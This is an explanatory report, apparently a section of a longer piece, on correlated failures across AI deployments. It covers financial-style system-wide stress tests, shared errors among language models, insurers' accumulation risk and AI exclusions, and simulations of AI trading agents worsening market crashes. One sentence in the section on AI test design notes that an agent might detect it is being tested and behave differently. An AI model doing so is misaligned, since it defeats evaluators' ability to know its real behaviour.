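A tester who applies only small shocks could therefore conclude that dense connections make a system safe, when the same connections would make it more fragile under a larger shock. This gives evaluators a reason to repeat any test of a connected system, including a group of AI agents, with shocks of several sizes. The result does not directly explain what happened to corporate bonds in the exercise, because losses in the model spread through unpaid debts, while the pressure on bonds came from sales.

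### A second exercise, on private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second exercise, covering private markets, in which funds buy companies or lend to them without using public exchanges. The Bank's governor wrote to Baroness Noakes that these markets have grown a great deal in two decades and that no economic downturn has tested them at their current size. Replaying a past crisis would therefore be of limited use.

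The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a five-year global recession. UK output falls by 4 per cent, inflation and the central bank's interest rate both peak at 7 per cent, and unemployment reaches 7.5 per cent. The longer period suits private loans and funds, where problems may appear only when a loan falls due or a fund ends. Forty-six firms are taking part voluntarily. After round 1, they will see the others' combined actions and can revise their answers.

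In November 2026, tradingcenter.it's *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato*, relying on a Bloomberg report, said the Bank of England was close to publishing interim results. The article illustrates the concern with ten lenders that each plan to lend €100 million. If each becomes slightly more cautious and cuts its plans by a fifth, companies receive €200 million less in total. Whether this does harm depends on whether another lender steps in, and each of the ten may assume that one will. The final report is due in 2027.

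### What a similar test of AI would need

The Bank of England could run these exercises because it could bring the firms together, keep their data confidential and get meaningful answers about what they would do. These conditions hold only partly for AI developers and the companies that deploy their models.

The regulators of UK banks, asset managers and pension schemes supported the first exercise. Banque de France and the Bank of England stress that firms need to know the authorities will not use the results to assess them individually. The nearest equivalents in AI deal with one developer at a time. Neither UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra nor the outside review of the July 2026 incident brought several developers and their customers into a shared scenario. If admissions could be used against it in court, a company might also hesitate to say that its agent would behave badly.

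An AI developer can record every message and action of an agent, in more detail than a bank could record its traders' decisions, but different companies hold different parts of the record. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could see the intrusion, while OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible. For its exercise, the Bank of England collected information from both sides of each relationship under agreed safeguards and published only combined results. Shops and couriers would probably want similar protection before sharing their agents' instructions and customers' conversations.

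AI companies could show how they would respond to a scenario better than financial firms can. A pension scheme can only predict what its trustees would decide, although a written plan for which assets to sell makes that prediction more reliable. An AI company can run its actual agent through the scenario a thousand times. The results could still mislead if the agent detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The company also needs its customers' cooperation, because they control the agent's instructions, tools and permissions.

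The G7 report names AI among the subjects that would suit a system-wide exercise, and the Bank of England now lists the behaviour of groups of agents among the challenges that recent AI incidents have illustrated. In a small version using the refund agents, the organiser would give several shops and couriers the same event, such as a day on which parcel tracking fails. Each company would run its own agent and report the claims it made, paid or refused. The organiser would then add up the claims and repeat the test with the resulting queues and delays. This could show that every shop and courier expects the other side to pay. It would not expose the refund loop, because the agents would never exchange messages.

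## Errors shared across many deployments

Deployments can fail together even if they never communicate. In the earlier example, agents at two shop chains misread the same new date format. A model's failure rate does not show how many deployments will fail at once.

### Why a failure rate is not enough

If 1,000 shops each run a refund agent that fails on 1 per cent of days, an average of ten agents will fail per day.

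The spread around that average depends on the error correlation. Let N be the number of deployments, p the chance that each one fails, and r the correlation between any two of them. If failures are independent, r is 0, and if deployments always fail together, it is 1. The variance of the number of failures is:

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

Each deployment contributes p(1 − p) to the variance on its own, plus r times that amount for each of the other N − 1 deployments. With 1,000 deployments, each is paired with 999 others, so even a small correlation r can add more variance than the deployments contribute on their own.

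The table compares r = 0 with r = 0.1. Both values and the 1 per cent failure rate are illustrative. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that two given agents both fail on the same day about once in 920 days, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, indicates how far a typical day is from the average.

| | Independent failures | Failure rate varies by day | One common fault |
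|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Days with no failures | 0.004% | 65% | 0.01% |
| Days with 100 or more failures | Practically none | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Days when all 1,000 agents fail | Practically none | Practically none | 0.1% |

The formula gives the standard deviation but not the chance of a very bad day, which also depends on how failures cluster. The third column uses a beta-binomial model, in which each day's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution with an average of 1 per cent and the agents then fail independently at that rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) uses the same kind of model for repeated answers from one language model. In the last column, a single fault disables every agent on about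 one day in 1,000, and on other days they fail independently.

In the beta-binomial case, someone who checked the agents on a single day would probably see no failures. Although the last two columns have the same failure rate and correlation, 100 or more agents fail at once about 25 times as often in one as in the other. Evaluators therefore need to record how many deployments fail at once, as well as how strongly failures are correlated between pairs of deployments.

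Adding more deployments does not average out the errors they share. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day and failures are independent, the share of agents that fail gets closer to 1 per cent as the number of agents grows. If failures have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of that share stays above about 3 percentage points however many agents there are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with an illustrative calculation in which faults average out across a large group only when each agent has its own model.

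### Copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how far copies of a model make the same mistakes. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models.

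Averaging the answers of 30 copies therefore reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent for the median model. If the copies' errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. Letting the copies debate made their answers much more alike but hardly more accurate. Making their answers more random changed a team's error by at most about 1 per cent.

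When a question misled a model, it misled nearly every copy in the same direction, even though the copies had not influenced one another before the debate. Zhang and Martinez found a similar pattern when seven models judged whether answers were correct. On the evenly balanced part of their benchmark, ten judgements of one item by the same model contained only as much information as one or two independent judgements.

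Copies of a model that answer different questions don't necessarily make errors together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern in errors across questions when one model's answers were drawn independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples in the prompt or the same random seed (the number that sets the model's random choices). Two shops using the same model may therefore have independent failures on ordinary days, but fail together when both have to handle the same new date format or receive the same faulty instructions.

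This suggests a rough way to estimate r for a portfolio. Suppose two agents face equivalent inputs on one day in nine and unrelated inputs on the other days. If their errors on equivalent inputs have a correlation of 0.906, their overall correlation is about 0.906 / 9, or 0.1. If no two of the 1,000 shops used the same model, the figure of 0.591 would apply instead, and the overall correlation would be about 0.066. The standard deviation would then fall from about 32 failures to about 26, a modest gain for so much variety. This is only a guide, because Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in numerical estimates, and refund agents may behave differently.

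### Different models with similar errors

Two studies from 2025 found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71.

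When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, Helm, and 42 per cent of the time on the larger one, from Hugging Face. If models picked wrong answers at random, those figures would be 33 per cent and about 13 per cent. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a shared error does as much damage to a portfolio when it comes from a tempting wrong answer as when it comes from a flaw the models have in common.

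Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points on Helm. Kim and colleagues estimate by regression that two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. So on Helm, a buyer who chose two very accurate models from different companies would usually get more similar errors than one who chose two average models from the same company.

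Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

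On questions with four options, two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy would agree about 81 per cent of the time. Two models with the same accuracy that agreed 90 per cent of the time would have a similarity score of about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions did not explain much of this trend, and Goel and colleagues did not establish its cause. The study covered only multiple-choice questions, so it does not show whether the trend holds for long conversations or for agents that use tools.

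*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found highly correlated errors among three recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 0.68, because each judge was wrong on only about 30 pairs.

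Even high pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group of models fails together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of language models was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Researchers disagree about how much variety a second supplier adds. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data, the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. Highly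 accurate models therefore do not always make similar errors, and a correlation measured on one kind of task may not apply to another.

Buyers may be able to reduce shared errors by choosing models whose writing differs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the text of 38 models by measuring how much one model's answer helped a compression program shorten another's. Models whose writing differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The least similar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

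Shared errors also weaken pre-release tests in which one language model grades another. Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the graded models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of grader and model against answers known to be correct.

### The monoculture argument

Organisations that use the same algorithm may make worse decisions as a group, even though each has chosen the best algorithm available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, made this argument about hiring. Suppose two firms hire one after the other. The second firm could assess the remaining candidates independently, but if it uses the same ranking as the first, it takes the next name on the list and inherits any mistake in the ranking. Each firm may still do better individually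 with the more accurate algorithm, so both adopt it and may hire worse people between them, even if the algorithm never suffers a sudden fault.

Systems that share errors may also all reject the same person. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues called this outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) and proposed that systems built from shared components would produce it more often. Their results for systems built on the same foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many uses) were mixed, so sharing a component does not always lead to the same decision.

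Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. In one simulation, 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants randomly and independently, only about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have received none. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference reflects errors.

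Using a variety of models has a drawback if it means using weaker ones. When each simulated employer could hire only one person, employers did best with the latest models from several companies, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection. Among the language-model arrangements, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Applicants were more likely to get a job they preferred when every employer used the same model, because those it rated highly received several offers and could choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives an upper limit on the loss of overall welfare in one type of hiring market and finds no grave risk there.

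Combining several models' answers is often no more accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to give the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

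These comparisons measure average accuracy, but a portfolio with a good average can still suffer a disaster. Suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, which fails on only one day in 1,000, but on that day every agent fails. The average is one failure per day. If the shops instead use separate, weaker models that each fail independently on 1 per cent of days, an average of ten agents fail per day, but more than 30 will almost never fail on the same day.

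The shared model causes a tenth as many failures as the weaker but varied models, so it is the better choice if the total harm is just the sum of the individual harms, as with small wrongful refunds that shops can recover later. The varied models may be better if the agents serve as backups for one another, or if people can repair 30 failures in a day but not 1,000. Customers can't make this choice if the developer reports only an average failure rate.

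### Why insurers fear many claims from one cause

Insurers have long dealt with the same problem in other kinds of business. An insurer uses premiums from many policyholders to pay the claims of a few, which works as long as most policyholders do not claim at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects $10 million in claims and holds $20 million to cover them. If the claims are independent, they exceed $20 million in less than 0.2 per cent of years. If they have a correlation of 0.1 under a beta-binomial model, they exceed it in about 12 per cent of years, although the average cost is the same.

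Insurers call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) defines it as the possibility that a single cause produces correlated losses for many policyholders. The paper describes the risk from AI as low for now, or manageable through exclusions, because most deployments are for narrow tasks. It predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on a few developers and give AI more serious tasks.

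*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from a single customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from the failure of an AI provider. The paper contrasts such a failure with hurricanes, which start outside the insured businesses and have a strength that insurers can measure. Insurers can also spread their hurricane risk by selling policies in different regions, but that does little to spread the risk from a model that businesses use in every region.

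### The AI exclusions

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims were likely to increase.

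The exclusions differ greatly in breadth. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes standard wording published in January 2026 by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for US insurers. One version removes generative AI from cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes it only from cover for personal and advertising injury. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to any claim arising from actual or alleged use of AI by anyone.

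Chubb's approach is the most relevant to the portfolio problem. Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients at once. A shop with such a policy could claim if its own agent failed, but perhaps not if the same fault affected every shop's agent.

Insurers have reasons besides correlated failure to exclude AI claims, so not every exclusion is evidence of it. Berkley's wording excludes isolated claims as well as widespread ones. The law firm Fenwick says the reasons insurers give include the difficulty of understanding AI systems and modelling the losses. Insurers also have a commercial interest in avoiding claims they did not price. The exclusions show that insurers are worried about AI, but not how large a shared loss would be.

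Exclusions have continued to spread. In November 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that they were appearing in general and professional liability policies and that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover. Specialist policies exist, but the reinsurer Munich Re limits its policy for errors by AI models to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of one specialist AI insurer told the newspaper that the billions of dollars of cover the largest AI companies want does not exist.

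When an insurance policy excludes a loss, the policyholder bears it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, therefore proposes that the US Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits and shares out liability for nuclear accidents. A backstop would help the victims of a shared failure, but without conditions it could also weaken the incentive to prevent one.

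### Accumulation scenarios in cyber insurance

Insurers went through a similar change with cyberattacks. As National Law Review explains, older policies often covered cyber losses because nothing excluded them, which insurers called "silent cyber". Insurers later added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Those policies also have an accumulation problem, because thousands of customers may depend on the same cloud provider or software.

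Cyber insurers deal with this partly through accumulation scenarios. They assume, for example, that a large cloud provider has failed for three days, and identify the policyholders that depend on it. They then estimate each policyholder's loss, apply the terms of its policy and add up the payments. This stress test assesses the insurer's whole portfolio, and the insurer can run it without knowing exactly how likely the assumed event is.

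The same method works for the 1,000 insured shops. Suppose 400 use model A, 350 use model B, and 250 do not know which model their supplier uses. In the scenario, a faulty update to model A causes wrongful refunds that cost each affected shop $200,000, and each shop pays the first $50,000. The insurer would pay $150,000 to each of the 400 shops, or $60 million in total. If all 250 uncertain shops also used model A, the total would rise to $97.5 million.

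An insurer with $50 million available could limit its total payment for any one event, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), stop selling policies to shops that use model A, or exclude the event from coverage, as Chubb reportedly does. But it can choose sensibly only if it knows who uses which model, and in this example shops with missing records account for more than a third of the possible loss.

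Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen considers failures that hit many organisations at once among the hardest AI risks to insure. His study, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, recommends low policy limits and scenario-based pricing. His databases of AI incidents grew by roughly 30 to 62 per cent a year, but he warns against treating those figures as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect better reporting and wider use of AI.

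### What a portfolio test of AI would need

The first requirement is a record of which deployments share a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers and regulators find it difficult to monitor the full range of applications a model supports. A useful record would include the exact model version and anything else the deployments have in common, such as an instruction template, a safety filter or a payment tool, because any of these could be the common cause of a failure.

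Knowing who supplies each system is not enough to tell whether the systems will share errors. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that several vendors may build on the same foundation model, so buying from all of them does not spread the risk of an error in that model. Public information can also miss a connection between models. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

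Evaluators would then give many deployments the same inputs and record which ones fail on each. Suppose two refund agents each fail in 100 of 10,000 situations, and both fail in 11 of them. Independent agents would both fail in about one. The correlation is the excess of joint failures over that expected rate, divided by p(1 − p):

(0.0011 − 0.0001) / 0.0099 ≈ 0.1

Separate reports on each agent would show only that it had failed 1 per cent of the time. Much of the data needed to compare models' errors already exists, because benchmarks often test many models on the same questions. Goel and colleagues want researchers to release each model's answer to every question along with its overall score, and Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track correlations between models continuously. These proposals cover only models, but a portfolio test also has to cover each deployment's instructions,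 tools and safeguards.

Evaluators could find out how much of the correlation comes from the shared model by giving one of two agents a separately trained model and leaving everything else the same. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* proposes this kind of comparison for insurers' own models. If the two agents still failed together, the cause might be a shared tool or a situation that misleads both models.

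A test that gives deployments the same inputs measures what happens when they face the same situation, but evaluators also need to know how often that happens. A developer could estimate this after release by recording when failures occur in different customers' deployments and checking whether they coincide. The developer may see the traffic but not the resulting losses, which its customers or their insurers would have to report. Insurers have some power to obtain these records, since they can require them as a condition of cover. Because losses are measured in money, insurers can also add them up, which evaluators cannot do with most test scores.

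Choosing the inputs remains difficult. A random sample of recent customer requests would represent ordinary days, when the agents may rarely fail together. Evaluators would also need to include changes that could reach many deployments at once, such as a new date format, a change in tax rates or a faulty update to a payment tool. They would still miss a shared fault if nobody thought of the input that triggers it.

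## Stress tests for AI in financial markets

AI agents that trade in the same market affect one another even if they never exchange messages, because when one sells shares, the price falls for the others. Members of the UK Parliament want regulators to run stress tests for this danger.

### The Treasury Committee's proposal

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee also urged the regulators to give up their "wait and see" approach.

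Three months earlier, the Treasury Committee had discussed the idea with Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Hall said the question was whether AI would change the shocks that financial firms might face, and that the Bank's stress tests "may start to incorporate AI-based scenarios". He was not sure that AI would create really new risks rather than develop existing ones.

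At the same hearing, the FCA's David Geale said that in many cases the risk already exists and AI perhaps makes it worse. He would not expect his supervisors to examine individual AI models. They use signs such as complaints to check whether customers get the results a firm intended, and they hold a named senior manager responsible. This approach suits a chatbot that misleads customers, but it is less suited to a wave of selling, because each firm's agent may do exactly what its client wanted.

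The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA replied to the report, and the committee published their replies on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" description in the Bank's reply but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for understanding AI (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

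Breeden described three projects at the Bank. It is developing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, to inform its wider stress testing. It is adding AI scenarios to tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns. It is also working with authorities abroad on simulations to study when AI trading agents might "herd", or act alike, and so worsen a crisis.

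The simulations come closest to what the committee wanted, but the Bank did not promise to put firms through an AI-specific stress test. It had some reason to hold back, since the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) had found no sign that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. But the FPC expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. As of December 2026, neither regulator appears to have published an AI-specific stress test or results from the herding simulations.

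### How prudent sales could become a crash

The feared sequence has six steps:

1. Bad news pushes share prices down sharply.
2. Many AI agents read the same news and prices, and reach similar conclusions about the risk.
3. Each agent sells some shares to keep its client's risk within an agreed limit.
4. Traders who would normally buy hold back because prices are moving fast, so each sale lowers the price further.
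5. Prices fall again and become more volatile.
6. The agents respond to the new fall by selling more.

*One Advisor for the Whole World?* provides some evidence for the second step. It put the same investment problem to leading language models in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice varied between models but hardly varied between countries. People in different countries may therefore make similar trades if they consult the same model.

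The third step is sensible for each client individually. Suppose an agent must keep a portfolio's annual volatility, the usual size of its ups and downs, at or below 12 per cent. If volatility doubles to 24 per cent, the agent can return to the limit by selling half of the client's shares. But if many agents do this on the same day, their sales make prices more volatile, which leads to more sales.

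The total fall depends on how strongly each round of selling feeds the next. If a 1 per cent fall causes sales that lower prices by a further *g* per cent, and each further fall has the same effect in proportion, the total fall is:

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g) per cent

With *g* at 0.5, the original fall doubles, and with *g* at 0.8, it becomes five times as large. With *g* at 1 or above, the fall would never stop. In real markets, prices usually fall less than in proportion to sales, so four times the sales may cause only about twice the fall. This tends to make *g* smaller as selling grows, which slows the spiral.

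Automated selling has contributed to crashes before. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Automated trading programs played a part, but they did not use modern AI. In October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion in portfolios that followed formulas for selling as prices fell. These episodes show that simple rules can produce the later steps of the sequence. Researchers have begun to use simulations to test whether AI agents would behave in the same way.

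### Thirty AI investors in one fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published without endorsing its views, replaced human investors with AI agents in a standard economic model of a run on a fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them have to choose between taking out 1 unit of money now and staying in. The fund sells assets at a loss to pay those who leave, which reduces what remains for everyone else. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives:

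2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is a number up to 1 that measures the strength of the economy. When θ = 0.6, each investor gets 1.2 if everyone stays, which is better than leaving. If the other 29 active investors leave, the one who stays gets about 0.79, which is worse than leaving. The break-even point is 20 departures. The right choice depends on what the others do whenever θ is between about 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range an investor should always leave, and above it always stay.

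The researchers compared two kinds of AI agent. The first kind, Q-learning agents, started with no knowledge of the game and learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. Each agent kept one estimate of the value of leaving and another of the value of staying. After each round, it moved the estimate for the choice it had just made a tenth of the way towards the result. The second kind were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model. Each copy received the same written description of the game and made one decision.

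| Version of the game | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All leave below about 0.56, and all stay above it | Divided between about 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund may default | Tend to leave until θ is about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Each agent has a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ | Leave more often than theory predicts when the estimates are poor | Close to the theory |

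The result closest to a bank run came from a version in which the fund could default. There, θ is the chance that the fund's investments succeed, and investors who stay get nothing if the investments fail. The average return is the same as before, so investors who care only about average return should not change their behaviour. The language-model agents hardly changed theirs, but the Q-learning agents left even when staying was clearly better.

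Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect". With θ at 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Five defaults in a row would reduce an agent's estimate to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from leaving. The agent then starts to leave, so it rarely gets to learn that staying usually pays. Its leaving also lowers the others' returns, which makes them more likely to leave. When the researchers made defaults less costly but kept the average return the same, the agents left less often.

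The language-model agents had a different problem. They were copies of one model with identical instructions, and they worked out the break-even point almost exactly in their written reasoning, but they disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to see the benefit of staying, so they stayed. Others assumed the worst, or gave each investor an even chance of leaving, and left.

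This complicates the simple monoculture account, in which agents that share a model all sell together. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of a model usually make the same errors on numerical questions, which have a correct answer. The fund game may have two reasonable answers, and small variations in how the model ran were enough to change which one the copies chose. When each copy had its own imperfect estimate of θ, all of them expected the others to leave below some threshold, and their behaviour became predictable again.

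When agents are divided over whether to leave, a full run is less likely, but a supervisor would find it harder to predict how many will leave. Fewer language-model agents chose to leave when the instructions did not mention funds or investing, even though the payoffs were the same. A stress test that uses only one set of instructions could therefore give a misleading result.

The experiment tested only one language model, and each copy decided once, without seeing what the others did. Real trading agents would watch prices and could change their decisions. The experiment also did not mix the two kinds of agent, as a real market might.

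### A market with AI financial advisers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, independent researcher Kohli (2026) simulated a whole market to find out whether AI agents that manage people's savings would make market falls worse. Kohli also wanted to know whether the cause would be the number of clients using the agents, the automation of their trading, or their reliance on a few models.

The simulated market contains shares in 20 large US companies. Kohli built its ordinary price movements from blocks of real daily returns between 1990 and 2022, then added the effect of the agents' trades. Each agent assesses the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half the agents have a volatility limit like the one described above. Thirty per cent of agents halve a client's investment after a loss of 15 per cent. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price movements.

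These agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli used published measurements of real models to decide how similar the agents' views should be. In the main version, one company's model serves 80.5 per cent of clients, which was one provider's share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. About half of the variation in a model's views is common to all models, and 40 per cent of the variation in an agent's views comes from its client's circumstances.

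With these figures, millions of agents have views about as varied as those of two independent investors. The calculation uses a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, which is 0.66 here:

1 / [0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)] ≈ 2.0

Here 0.6 is the fraction of the variation that does not come from clients, and 0.48 is the fraction of the models' outputs that is common to all of them. Even if thousands of small providers replaced the few large ones, the result would rise only to 3.5, because their models' outputs would still overlap considerably.

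If the monoculture argument is right, such similar views should lead to larger crashes. Kohli measured the fall that the agents themselves cause in a five-day period so bad that only 1 per cent of periods are worse.

| What changed | Effect on the fall caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Share of the market that agents manage: 1, 5 or 15 per cent | 0.62, 1.41 or 2.16 per cent |
| Constant checks and immediate trades, compared with monthly reviews | 1.47 to 1.90 times as large |
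| Clients move from many independent models to a single one | No increase |

Adoption and automation both made falls worse, though the effect of automation is uncertain. At 5 per cent adoption the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79. Concentration did not make falls worse, because an agent's view of individual shares mostly leads it to sell one and buy another. If all the agents agree, some prices rise and others fall, and the market average hardly moves. The average falls when the agents' risk rules make them all reduce their investments at once.

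Of the possible remedies, dividing clients among ten equal providers made no measurable difference. Giving agents different risk limits and response times cut the fall by 52 per cent, and spreading each trade over five days cut it by 24 per cent. Combining these two measures with a cap on the agents' trading on extreme days cut it by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to clients. Varied limits worked best against selling triggered by volatility, and slower trading against selling after losses.

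Concentration did matter when a model was wrong. Kohli made one provider's model too pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider served about 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.19 per cent when it served 10 per cent. Having several providers limits the harm from one faulty model, but not the harm from a false report that misleads all of them.

The result against the monoculture story partly reflects the design of Kohli's simulation. The agents' risk rules do not depend on which company's model they use, so changing the mix of companies cannot make those rules more varied. If real language models decided when to reduce risk, clients of the same model might all sell at once, and concentration could matter much more. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, do find that similarity can lead to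 instability. They model traders whose AI systems interpret the state of the market in similar ways, and investigate how this alone can destabilise prices.

Kohli acknowledges other limits. The simulation leaves out bonds and shares in smaller companies, whose prices react more strongly to sales. It also leaves out investors who might anticipate the agents' sales and either buy the cheap shares or sell first. Nobody yet has enough data on real AI agents' trades to check the results.

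### Adding AI agents to seven past crises

Kohli also replayed daily share prices from seven crises with AI agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The third column of the table shows how much the agents changed the fall from peak to trough, with a 95 per cent margin of error. The last column shows the largest fall they caused at any point, even if prices later recovered.

| Crisis | Fall without agents (%) | Change with agents (percentage points) | Largest fall caused by agents (%) |
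|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of LTCM | 25.3 | +2.5 ± 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000–01, dot-com shares | 26.3 | +1.1 ± 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8 | −1.5 ± 0.3 | 6.0 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8 | +1.8 ± 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2 | +0.9 ± 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 2020, Covid | 39.7 | +8.6 ± 1.1 | 9.4 |
| 2022, falling market | 17.8 | −0.2 ± 1.0 | 2.1 |

In the replays, the agents made the fast crash of 2020 much worse but the slow decline of 2008 slightly less deep. In 2008 they sold early, then started buying again before the market reached its lowest point. A regulator who replayed only 2008 might conclude that AI agents were fairly harmless.

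### What a replay can show

A replay uses historical prices, which don't reflect how the AI agents' trades would have moved the market. Suppose shares fell 5 per cent on Monday and 3 per cent on Tuesday in a real crisis. In the replay, the agents react to Monday's fall with sales that would lower prices by another 1 per cent on Tuesday. If the tester sticks to the historical prices, the agents still see a 3 per cent fall that day. They never react to the effect of their own sales, so no selling spiral can develop.

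Kohli let the agents' trades move prices, but everyone else in the replay still behaved as they had at the time. If AI agents had made the March 2020 market crash steeper, central banks might have intervened sooner, and other investors might have bought earlier or panicked.

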